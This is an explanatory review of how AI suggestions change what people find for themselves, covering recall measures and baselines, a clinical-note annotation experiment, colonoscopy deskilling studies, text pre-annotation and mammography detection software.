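# How reviewing AI suggestions changes what people find for themselves

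## What is measured and against what baseline

People who search documents, medical images or computer code increasingly start from a copy that software has partly marked. For example, a reviewer might open a doctor's note in which a program has highlighted most of the diagnoses and drugs. The reviewer corrects the highlights and adds whatever the program missed, which are rather different kinds of work. In several fields, researchers have found that people given a partly marked copy find fewer of the unmarked items than they would have found in a clean one, sometimes even though the finished result is better overall. How large that drop looks depends heavily on what researchers count and what they compare it with.

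### Items, recall and kinds of error

An *item* is anything the person is supposed to find, such as a phrase to label, a lesion on a scan or a bug. A *suggested item* is one that the software has already proposed. An *unsuggested item* is a real item that the software did not propose, so it enters the result only if the person finds it. *Coverage* is the share of all real items that the software proposes. *Total recall* is the share of all real items that end up in the final result, whether the software or the person found them. *Unsuggested recall* is the share of unsuggested items that the person finds. Calculating any of these measures requires a reference list of the real items, which experts usually draw up separately.

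*Initiative* means adding items without a prompt. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) chose the labelling of medical notes as their test task partly because it requires initiative, since annotators have to decide which words need a label. Researchers can observe initiative through unsuggested recall, or through search behaviour such as how long someone looks at unmarked regions. *Self-reported agency*, which is what people report about their own effort or thoroughness, is measured separately and can differ from their behaviour.

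Software can lead people to make *omission errors*, where they miss something because the software did not point it out, and *commission errors*, where they accept something wrong because the software proposed it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous prescription on their list. Students missed the danger in 49.1% of scenarios when the prescribing system gave no alerts, and in 8.3% when it gave correct alerts. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alarm about a safe one, they missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios. They also withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of these scenarios, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

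Students missed 49.1% of dangerous prescriptions without software and 77.8% with faulty alerts. Since they often missed them unassisted, a single miss with the software can't be classed as an omission error. Only the excess over the unassisted rate, about 29 percentage points, can be attributed to the software. Even that excess has two possible sources, because the faulty alerts always combined a missing warning with a false alarm. Students may have relied on the software to warn them, or they may have assumed the job was done after dealing with one apparent problem in a short list.

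Several related terms are easy to confuse with reduced initiative. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking, and it can produce both omission and commission errors. By the usual definition, set out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, *complacency* occurs when a person monitors an automated system less than some norm requires and failures result. Someone therefore has to specify how much monitoring would have been enough. *Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer on a later judgement, as when a reviewer sees a tumour labelled stage II and settles on a stage close to that. It can occur without software, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists it among the typical errors of clinicians working unaided.

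Reduced initiative is a simpler notion than any of these. It means that a person recalls less of what was not suggested, or searches less, than they would have without suggestions. Possible causes include automation bias and a deliberate decision to save effort. A reviewer can carefully correct every bad suggestion and still add very little.

There is some evidence that the omissions come from having an aid. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. People missed events with the aid that they would not have missed without it, so a general tendency towards complacency could not explain the omissions. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not err. Because people do better where the aid works and worse where it fails, a single overall score is uninformative.

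### How total recall can rise while the person finds less

Take an invented document with 100 real items, of which the software suggests 75.

| | Real items | Found alone | In the result with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 75 | 66 (88%) | 74 (99%) |
| Unsuggested | 25 | 18 (72%) | 14 (56%) |
| All | 100 | 84 (84%) | 88 (88%) |

The person working alone sees no suggestions, so the rows for that condition sort items by whether the software would have suggested them. With suggestions, total recall rises by 4 points, but recall of unsuggested items falls by 16. A product evaluation that reported only total recall, the bottom row, would not show that fall.

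Write R for total recall, c for coverage, a for the share of suggested items that the person keeps, and u for unsuggested recall. Every real item is either suggested or unsuggested, so

R = c·a + (1 − c)·u

In the example this gives 0.75 × 74/75 + 0.25 × 14/25 = 0.74 + 0.14 = 0.88.

Now let a₀ and u₀ be the shares of the same two sets of items that the person finds alone. Unassisted recall is R₀ = c·a₀ + (1 − c)·u₀. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

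R − R₀ = c·(a − a₀) − (1 − c)·(u₀ − u)

Assistance therefore raises total recall exactly when

c·(a − a₀) > (1 − c)·(u₀ − u)

For suggestions to increase the total found, the gain on suggested items, weighted by how many there are, has to exceed the loss on unsuggested items, weighted the same way. In the example, the person gains 8 items and loses 4. If they had found only 10 of the 25 unsuggested items, their total would have matched working alone. If they had stopped searching altogether, they would have found 74 items, ten fewer than working alone.

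If the four percentages in the example stayed fixed while coverage fell, assistance would break even at 60% coverage and do harm below that. In practice the percentages would change, because people presumably search differently when the software marks half the items than when it marks nearly all of them. The 60% figure is therefore an illustration, not a design threshold.

The gain on suggested items also cannot exceed c·(1 − a₀), which is small if the software mainly suggests items the reviewer would have found anyway. Suppose the reviewer alone would have found 73 of the 75 suggested items. Keeping 74 then gains one item, but if the reviewer misses four unsuggested items they would have found alone, the overall result is three items worse.

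The formula also counts every item equally. If an unsuggested item matters w times as much as a suggested one, the example's net benefit is 8 − 4w, which is zero at w = 2. This matters wherever software handles routine cases well and misses unusual ones. The formula leaves out false suggestions, so researchers interested in commission errors have to count them separately.

### Comparing like with like

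An unsuggested recall of 56% means little until it is compared with the share of the same items that the reviewer finds unaided. In the example, the reviewer working alone found 72% of the items that the software missed, so the loss is 16 points. The reviewer found 84% of all items when working alone, but using that figure as the baseline would overstate the loss by 12 points, because the items that the software missed were also harder for the person.

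The items that software misses are rarely a random sample. Levy and colleagues reported that existing programs extract only about half of the concepts in clinical notes fully correctly. Most of the correctly extracted concepts are common ones, such as diabetes and hypertension. The programs often fail on rare concepts and on procedures, which doctors describe in many different ways.

Items that a program misses are not necessarily hard for people, though, and the same researchers found that human errors followed different patterns from the software's. Comparing assisted recall of unsuggested items with overall unassisted recall can therefore also hide a loss. Suppose that someone working alone finds 60 of the 75 items the program would suggest and 24 of the 25 it would not, again 84 in all. With suggestions, they find 21 of the 25 unsuggested items, which is also 84%. The comparison would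 show no change, even though recall of unsuggested items had dropped from 96% to 84%.

Researchers can fix this by also running the software on the unassisted group's documents, hiding its output, and scoring both groups on the items it missed. If the experts who compile the reference list have seen the suggestions, they may overlook the same items as everyone else, and those items will then be left out of the denominator.

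That settles which items to compare. It leaves open whose unassisted work to use, and researchers have mostly chosen among three designs.

One baseline is a separate group that works on the same documents without AI suggestions. Both groups read the same documents, so document difficulty cannot explain a gap between their results, but the people differ in skill. Random assignment evens this out on average, but it is less reliable when each group has only a few specialists, because one unusually thorough reader can shift the result.

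Another baseline is each person's own earlier work on matched items, which removes differences between people. Levy and colleagues' study permits this comparison because its 18 clinicians annotated in two stages. However, the later documents may be harder than the matching suggests, and people may have improved with practice or got worse through tedium. Lyell and colleagues avoided much of this problem by randomly allocating their nine scenarios to conditions for each student and randomising the order, so that neither difficulty nor practice consistently favoured one condition.

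The third design has people read the same cases twice, with and without suggestions, after a gap long enough for them to forget. This holds the readers and cases constant. A mammography study that Sánchez describes used this design with ten readers and 60 examinations. Memory, practice and reading order can still affect the results. If everyone reads unaided first, familiarity can improve the second reading and hide a loss caused by the suggestions. With the order reversed, readers may remember some of the suggested marks when they read alone. Assigning half the readers to each order balances these effects if they are about equally strong in both directions.

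When before-and-after data are available for two groups, a *difference-in-differences* comparison can remove a shift that both groups share. Suppose that one group works alone throughout, and its recall on the items the software misses slips from 72% to 66% because the later documents are harder. A second group works alone and then with suggestions, and goes from 74% to 56%. Its raw fall is 18 points. Six of those points also appeared where there were no suggestions, which leaves 12 as the estimated effect:

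(56 − 74) − (66 − 72) = −18 + 6 = −12

The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without suggestions. It does not correct for a change that affects only one group, such as new management or a heavier workload.

### If AI use lowers unassisted skill

All these designs assume that "unassisted" means the same thing before and after people get used to the software. But long use of AI may weaken unaided searching, and the more it does, the better the software will look against a baseline collected afterwards. The reviewer in the earlier example found 84 items alone, including 18 of the 25 that the software missed, and 88 with suggestions, including 14 of those 25. After a year with the software, the same person might find only 78 alone, including 15 of the 25, while performance with suggestions stays the same. An evaluator who collects the baseline at that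 point will report that suggestions add ten items rather than four, and lose one unsuggested item rather than four.

The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, the inspection of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a *computer-aided detection* (CAD) system in late 2021. Such systems mark suspicious places on a medical image, here possible polyps on the live video. The centres were in a trial that switched the system on or off by date, so doctors still performed some procedures without it. The researchers compared those unassisted procedures with ones from the three months before the system was introduced. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, to give doctors time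 to get used to it.

Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The rate fell at all four centres. It fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre with the highest starting rate, which the researchers acknowledged could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without that centre, the rate calculated from their counts still fell from 24.7% to 20.2%.

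The detection rate was 25.3% in procedures with the AI switched on. The AI seems to add about 3 points when these procedures are compared with unassisted ones from the same months. But their detection rate is about 3 points lower than in the months before the AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems by comparing them with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. That is possible, but checking it would require knowing how much the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

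The adenoma detection rate doesn't measure recall, the share of existing adenomas that doctors find, because no one knows how many adenomas the patients had. A fall in the rate can mean that doctors missed more or that there were fewer to find, so differences between the two groups of patients matter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the expected rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The other measures were less alarming than the fall in the detection rate. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

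Critics focused on what else had changed at the centres. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might explain the fall. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits was more likely.

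Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that it was unclear whether all the later patients had been randomised to a procedure without AI, and that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. That time strongly affects how much they find. Most of these objections arise because the study had no centres that carried on without AI over the same months, which made a difference-in-differences comparison impossible.

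Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the same journal, accepted the result but disputed the gloomy interpretation. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and move their attention elsewhere, perhaps to exposing the whole bowel wall. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. Their explanation may well be right, but it is little comfort to a patient examined when the system was off. In a reply alongside the letter, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

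The closest later test, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with it, and after its removal. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the less experienced, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment was no different from the starting rate. Six of the 13 doctors ended lower than they started, five higher, and two were unchanged.

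This is reassuring, with reservations. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of roughly five points. The less experienced doctors were on average about two years into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Most importantly, Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided work after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without it. The Norwegian researchers themselves suggested that the effect might fade once the software is removed.

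That cannot be the whole explanation, because Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre where doctors did alternate between examination rooms with the system and an equal number without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without the system did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* noted that the research team included developers of the system.

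Detection rates may also hide a change in which growths doctors find. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study had found more invasive cancers without the system than with it, and suggested that its marks draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In groups of equal size, doctors found 31 cancers without the system and 16 with it, while the counts of high-grade adenomas were closer, at 79 and 72. *Reply to Henry and East* attributed the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients, and added that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, a size at which doctors hardly need prompting.

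Sánchez considers the Polish result a signal that needs confirmation, which seems about right. The studies so far fit a change of habits under particular working conditions better than a lasting loss of skill, but they cannot rule out either. The largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns doctors in training. None of the randomised trials in the meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* later tested its participants without AI.

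The safest baseline for measuring the effect of suggestions combines a record of people's work before the software is introduced with a comparison group that continues without it. This matters most when people use a system for months or years. It matters less in an experiment like that of Levy and colleagues, whose clinicians each annotated for about eight hours, though participants in newer experiments may already have habits formed by the AI they use at work.

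## Clinicians annotating medical notes

Levy and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether suggestions reduce initiative in text work. Their participants labelled the medical terms in hospital notes. At first they chose every phrase themselves, and later, in most cases, they started from notes in which software had already marked most of the phrases. People who started from marked notes found fewer of the unmarked phrases, although they all believed that the marks had made those phrases easier to label. The experiment was small, and other studies of pre-marked text have had mixed results, partly because most of the researchers counted something else.

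### Two searches in one task

Doctors' notes hold a lot of information that never reaches the structured parts of a patient's record, and researchers who want to use it have to label it first. A typical sentence is "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". An annotator has to find each phrase that names a clinical concept and link it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a standard medical vocabulary. In this example, "Pt" means patient rather than physical therapist, "carbo" is the cancer drug carboplatin, "ia" means injection into an artery rather than a joint, and "dc" means stopping the drug rather than discharging the patient. Phrases can also overlap. "Dirty UA" means an abnormal urine test and the "UA" within it means the test itself, so both need labels.

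Annotators search the note for phrases to label and the vocabulary for the matching labels. A note can contain more than a hundred such phrases, and annotators have no way of knowing how many are left. The researchers offered help with labels in Stage 1 and added help with phrases in Stage 2.

The 18 participants came from nine American institutions. Levy and colleagues call them clinicians and domain experts, but only four had finished medical school, and the other 14 were in their third or fourth year. The researchers paid them $20 an hour and trained them on short extracts, with feedback after each one. The software made mistakes in the training about as often as in the real notes, so participants could learn how far to trust it. In each stage they labelled text from three notes, the first on a video call while thinking aloud and the other two alone while recording their screens.

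### Stage 1: recommended labels

In Stage 1, participants had to find every phrase themselves. The six people in the *Standard* group saw ten recommended labels whenever they highlighted a phrase, and could pick one or search the vocabulary. The list included a correct label for 83% of phrases. The seven people in the *Weakened* group saw the same lists, except that the researchers had deleted the correct label for a quarter of the less obvious phrases, which lowered the figure to 73%. The remaining five people saw no recommendations and had to search for every label.

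The Standard group labelled an average of 375 phrases, and the group without recommendations labelled 337, so this kind of help did not make people look for fewer. The Standard group may have labelled more because the work was less tiring. They also took a median of 3 seconds to choose a label, rather than 6.

Participants usually noticed when a list was unhelpful. When the list included a correct label, they searched further only 17% of the time. When the program had no correct label to offer, the Standard group searched further 85% of the time and the Weakened group 82%.

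The Weakened group searched further for only 73% of the phrases whose labels had been deleted, apparently because they expected the program to suggest the right label. Some chose a similar but wrong label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have turned up "echocardiogram". Others concluded that no label existed. On average, the group got both phrase and label right for 53% of these items, compared with 76% in the other two groups. One of those groups had no recommendations, so for these phrases a list without the right answer was worse than no list. The three groups had almost the same recall, between 48% and 52%, on phrases that the program really could not label, so an incomplete list seems to do most harm where people expect it to be complete.

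### Stage 2: phrases marked in advance

For Stage 2, the researchers reassigned the participants at random and gave them new notes. Most people now saw notes in which the program had boxed and labeled some phrases. They could accept a box with one click, change its label or discard it. The program boxed phrases that exactly matched a term in the vocabulary. Its boxes covered 76% of the 449 phrases in the reference list, leaving roughly 108 for people to find without help. All of the boxes were around real phrases, and 85% had the right label.

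Four people saw only these boxes. Five others also saw a flag showing whether the program had high or low confidence in each label. Another five saw extra boxes, which the researchers had copied from the mistakes of existing programs, around text that did not need a label. Three people worked without boxes but had the same label recommendations from Stage 1 as everyone else, so the boxes were the only difference between them and the rest.

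People with boxes found a median of 58% of the phrases the program hadn't suggested, compared with 74% for people without them, a difference of about 17 phrases over three notes. The gap was wider for compound terms, with medians of 31% with boxes and 64% without. Everyone in the unassisted group labelled "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46% of the people with boxes did. Since the program looked for exact matches, it may have boxed only the word "thrombus", and a partly boxed phrase probably looks finished.

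Total recall was slightly higher with the boxes all the same. People kept over 99% of the suggestions that were entirely correct, while the median person without boxes found 89% of the same phrases. Medians from different groups do not combine exactly, but putting them into the formula for total recall gives a rough idea of the trade:

Gain on suggested phrases: 0.76 × (0.99 − 0.89) ≈ 0.08

Loss on unsuggested phrases: 0.24 × (0.74 − 0.58) ≈ 0.04

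The loss cancels about half of the gain. The remaining gain would be worthwhile if every phrase mattered equally, but developers want such annotations mainly to train better software, which learns least from phrases that existing programs already recognise. If annotators skip the phrases that one program missed, the next program trained on their work will learn that those phrases are not medical terms. Levy and colleagues worried about this loop, and thought the boxes were easier to defend where people use the labels directly.

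The researchers also compared each person's recall of unsuggested phrases in Stage 2 with their recall of the Stage 1 phrases that the program would not have boxed. On average, recall fell by 12% among people with boxes and rose by 4% among people without them (p = 0.01 for the interaction between stage and boxes). These seem to be percentage points, in which case the difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 16 points, the same as the gap between the two medians.

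### How far to trust the result

The fall itself is unlikely to be due to chance. Only one of the 14 people with boxes had higher recall of unsuggested phrases than in Stage 1. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

It is harder to show that the boxes caused the fall in recall. Tiredness or harder notes could also have lowered recall in Stage 2, and only a comparison with the unassisted group, which had three members, can rule that out. (The listed groups add up to 17 although 18 people took part, so there may have been a fourth.) That group may have had a small advantage, since anyone who had worked without label recommendations in Stage 1 had them in Stage 2. But even if we disregard the 4% rise, the 12% fall still needs an explanation. The boxes are the most likely one, but three people are too few to estimate the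 size of the effect precisely.

The stakes were also low because no patient's treatment depended on the labels, and the researchers acknowledged that people might have been more careful otherwise. They gave two different counts of the misplaced boxes, 21 and 32, but this doesn't affect the main result.

How much people's recall fell was not significantly correlated with how well they had done beforehand (r = 0.25, p > 0.3). Levy and colleagues concluded that the loss of initiative was independent of competence. But with at most 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

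### What the participants thought had happened

In the exit survey, everyone who had worked with boxes reported that they made it easier to label the remaining phrases. The researchers published four comments as representative, alongside each person's recall of the phrases that the program did not box, or would not have boxed:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Change (points) | Comment on adding new labels |
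|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 63% | 37% | −26 | "I made sure to double check" for parts without labels |
| User B | 71% | 56% | −15 | Reviewed sections in case of misses, but "the marked sections were fairly comprehensive" |
| User C | 68% | 58% | −10 | Boxes "actually made it easier to scan the remaining unmarked parts" |
| User D | 63% | 62% | −1 | Boxes "definitely freed up mental bandwidth" for the unmarked text |

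All of these comments could be true. User A may well have double-checked and still found far fewer phrases, because people rarely see what they have missed. User B was right that the boxes were fairly comprehensive, since they covered three quarters of the phrases. User D's account fits the measurements best, because recall barely changed. But the unassisted group improved slightly over the same period, so there is no sign that User D used the extra bandwidth.

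The comments show that self-reported agency is a poor substitute for measuring unsuggested recall. Users A and D both said they paid careful attention to the unmarked text, but their results differed by 25 points.

### Accepting, correcting and initiating

People in Stage 2 had three tasks. *Accepting* means keeping a suggestion that is right. *Correcting* means changing or discarding one that is wrong. *Initiating* means adding an item that the software did not suggest.

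| Behaviour | Measure | With boxes | Without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Correctly boxed phrases in the result | over 99% | 89% |
| Correcting | Wrong labels changed or discarded | 83% | – |
| Correcting | Boxes around the wrong text discarded | 67% | – |
| Initiating | Unsuggested phrases found | 58% | 74% |

Participants corrected wrong labels well on the whole, but their performance varied widely. Individuals let through between 8% and 58% of the wrong labels, and the person at 58% had done better than their group's average in Stage 1. Ten people accepted the label "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance and they could have looked up the definition with one click. The confidence flags made no visible difference, and participants said they paid them little attention.

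The figure for boxes around the wrong text is an average over five people, since only one group saw those boxes. Two of the five kept a box around "medical conditions. Exam", which runs across two sentences, and three kept one around "of the superior segment branch". Nobody in the other groups marked either phrase, so keeping these boxes was clearly a commission error.

Correcting a program's suggestions takes a different kind of attention from finding phrases it missed. A box around the wrong phrase shows reviewers where to look, but nothing marks an omitted phrase, so they will find it only if they keep reading as closely as they would in a note without suggestions. Someone who tests only whether reviewers catch wrong suggestions will therefore learn little about whether they find what the program left out.

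The timings suggest that the trouble lay in noticing phrases. Once people had highlighted an unsuggested phrase, they labelled it about as fast as they had labelled similar ones in Stage 1. Screen recordings showed that some of the fastest participants dealt with the boxes first, often in under a second each, and then went back to scan the remaining text. That makes the search for unsuggested phrases a second pass through a page that already looks full, which must be easy to cut short. (One of the remedies that Levy and colleagues proposed was to hold back the boxes until after a first pass.)

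The boxes also saved less time than people believed. Participants called the process "much faster", and they needed only 5 seconds rather than 7 to confirm a correct label. But when the label was wrong, they took about 5 seconds longer than people who started from scratch. One of the slowest participants, who took almost twice the median time, had the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels.

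Stage 1 fits the same division. Its recommendations appeared only after people had chosen a phrase themselves, and people kept choosing phrases at least as readily as before. Initiative seems to fall when people get help finding the items, rather than help labeling them. However, the experiment was not designed to isolate that difference, since the Stage 2 boxes supplied both a phrase and a label.

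### Other studies of pre-annotated text

Researchers have mostly studied *pre-annotation*, the marking of text in advance, as a way to save time. Levy and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies generally had two to four annotators and focused on overall agreement, either among the annotators or with a reference list. Such scores can stay high even when annotators find a smaller share of the items that weren't suggested to them.

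By those measures, several teams working with clinical text got encouraging results. *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2013) found that pre-annotation saved 14% to 22% of the time per item on clinical trial announcements, with no significant change in agreement or accuracy. The two annotators who worked on *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, a collection of 2,100 pathology reports, were also faster with pre-annotation, at about the same quality.

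Gobbel, Garvin and colleagues (2014), in *Assisted annotation of medical free text using RapTAT*, tested a tool that learns from annotators' corrections as they work. *Assisted annotation of biomedical text using rapTAT, an online learning-based tool*, a thesis on the same tool, reports that the tool cut the workload on 404 notes about heart failure treatment by roughly half. Annotators who used it also agreed with each other more than those who worked by hand. Higher agreement may not mean better annotation, though, because people who start from similar suggestions tend to agree on them, and if they all stop looking early, they will also agree on what to leave out.

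Pre-annotation works less well when the software is poor. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*, South, Mowery and colleagues had seven annotators look for names, dates and other identifying details in 1,535 sample medical documents. The software, trained on a different kind of document, found only 20% of the items, and two thirds of its suggestions were wrong. Annotators found 80% of the items (recall) with its suggestions and 82% without them. The share of their marked items that were right (precision) was 81% with suggestions and 91% without. The suggestions saved no time, probably because deleting so many wrong ones took as long as finding items unaided.

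South and colleagues did not report unsuggested recall separately, but it probably did not fall far. If annotators would have found 82% of both kinds of item in clean text, the drop was at most 7 points, less than half of the 16-point drop in Stage 2. It would be that large only if they caught every suggested item, which would put unsuggested recall at 75% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80). Annotators may have kept searching because the software was so plainly missing things. However, the researchers compiled the reference list from the annotators' own marks, so it leaves out anything that all of them missed.

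These results are mixed, and *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018), by the developers of another annotation tool, still describes the benefit of pre-annotation as an open question. How much it helps evidently depends on the software and the text, and time savings don't show what people overlook.

*Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* has a more suitable design for studying initiative. In one condition, the software marked the drugs named in a product label but not the interactions between them, so participants had to find every interaction without suggestions. Participants also did one unassisted round at the start and another at the end, which helps to separate the effect of suggestions from the effect of practice. But a whole missing category is much more obvious than a few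 missing phrases, and the marked drugs may help people spot the interactions. A good result in that condition would not show that people also notice an occasional drug that the software missed.

Large language models have since brought pre-annotation to tasks without a clear right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. When workers saw no suggestions, only 40% of the labels proposed by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, were chosen by a majority of the five workers on the quotation. When workers saw the proposed labels, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the researchers displayed them. Workers were more confident with suggestions but no faster.

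This is strong evidence about how people accept suggestions. It also shows that pre-annotation can inflate the software's measured performance. GPT-4's score on a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted workers' labels as the reference. The study offers little evidence about what people find for themselves, because the workers answered a question about every theme for each quotation and didn't have to search for items. Overlap with the model's proposals also cannot show whether workers overlooked themes the model left out.

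*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring initiative because it counted what people added. Five annotators labelled words in Brazilian television news by the kind of situation each word evokes, such as buying or moving. They labelled some sentences by hand, then labelled different ones starting from the output of a program built on a language model. They averaged 160 labels per document with the program and 129 by hand, which looks like the opposite of what happened to the clinicians.

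But most of those 160 labels were suggestions that the annotators had kept or edited, and they added only 17.5 per document themselves. They labelled something in 237 of the 311 sentences by hand and in 275 with the program. The average number of labels per labelled sentence was much closer, at about 6.5 by hand and 7.0 with the program. The suggestions seem to have helped mainly by getting annotators to label sentences they would otherwise have skipped, which is useful but different from finding what the software missed.

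Belcavello and colleagues deliberately used no reference list, because they regard several readings of the same word as legitimate. Unsuggested recall therefore can't be calculated from their totals. For a rough check, someone could find the labels in their hand-labelled versions of the same documents that the program had missed, and count how many of those the assisted annotators added.

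## Lesions that detection software leaves unmarked

Medical images allow a cleaner test than hospital notes, because a biopsy or a later scan can settle whether a patient had cancer, regardless of what the software marked or anyone saw at the time. Most of the experiments use mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. When researchers have looked separately at cancers the software missed, readers have usually caught fewer of them with the software than without it. They may have caught fewer because they searched less, but that is less clear. Researchers have measured searching in several ways, often on images where the software was right, and a radiologist can also see an unmarked cancer and dismiss it.

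### Marks, missing marks and search effort

CAD software usually marks a suspicious place with a box or a symbol. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied an early system that had marked about 90% of cancers in a previous evaluation. It also averaged two marks per patient, nearly all of them false in ordinary screening, where few women have cancer. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to places a reader might overlook, and left the reader to judge what was there. Newer systems, usually sold as AI, also score each mark for how likely it is to be cancer.

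A cancer that the software leaves unmarked is an item the AI did not suggest. The image may have no marks, or marks only in the wrong places. Either way, the cancer looks the same to readers with and without the software. If readers with the software miss it more often, the cause must be the marks elsewhere, the lack of a mark, or some difference between the readers or the occasions on which they read the image.

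Radiologists refer to recall as *sensitivity*, which here means the share of cancers for which a reader asks for further tests. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients for whom the reader doesn't ask for further tests. Both measure what the reader decided rather than what the reader saw, so a fall in sensitivity doesn't by itself show that anyone searched less.

Time alone doesn't show how thoroughly someone searched an image, because any extra seconds may have gone to examining the software's marks. Eye trackers record *fixations*, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail, so researchers can measure how many there were, how long they lasted and how much of the image they covered. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, for example, measured the share of the breast that lay within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance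 and Visual Search*, 2025).

These measures can change in opposite directions, since people may look at less of an image but spend longer on each place. None of them shows that a search got worse, because a good searcher may skip regions that rarely contain lesions. To interpret a change in searching, researchers need to know whether people found more or fewer of the unmarked lesions on the same images.

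Eye tracking can also separate three ways of missing a lesion. In a *search error*, the reader never looks at it. In a *recognition error*, the reader looks at it too briefly to register it. In a *decision error*, the reader examines it and judges it harmless. The software's failure to mark a lesion could lead to any of these errors. All three lower unsuggested recall, the share of unmarked lesions that readers find, even though a reader who makes a decision error has searched the image.

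### Experienced readers with and without CAD

Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what readers do when CAD fails. They had access to data from a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without marks, and in which the marks made no significant difference to overall sensitivity or specificity. But the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few for their purposes. They therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, and chose them so that the software had missed 20. (The paper's abstract puts its failures at half of the cancers, but the table of cases gives 20 of 30.)

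Twenty readers from the trial examined the new cases with CAD. The researchers did not warn them that the software would miss about twice the share of cancers it had missed before. The readers' sensitivity was only 52%, low enough that the cancers might have been invisible, so the researchers recruited 19 other readers to examine the same cases without CAD. Their sensitivity was 68%.

| Cancers | Number | Caught without CAD | Caught with CAD |
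|---|---|---|---|
| No mark anywhere on the image | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% |

Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers used their comments to exclude six cancers as probably undetectable. This raised both groups' scores, but readers without CAD still caught more of the remaining unmarked cancers (54%) than readers with CAD (33%).

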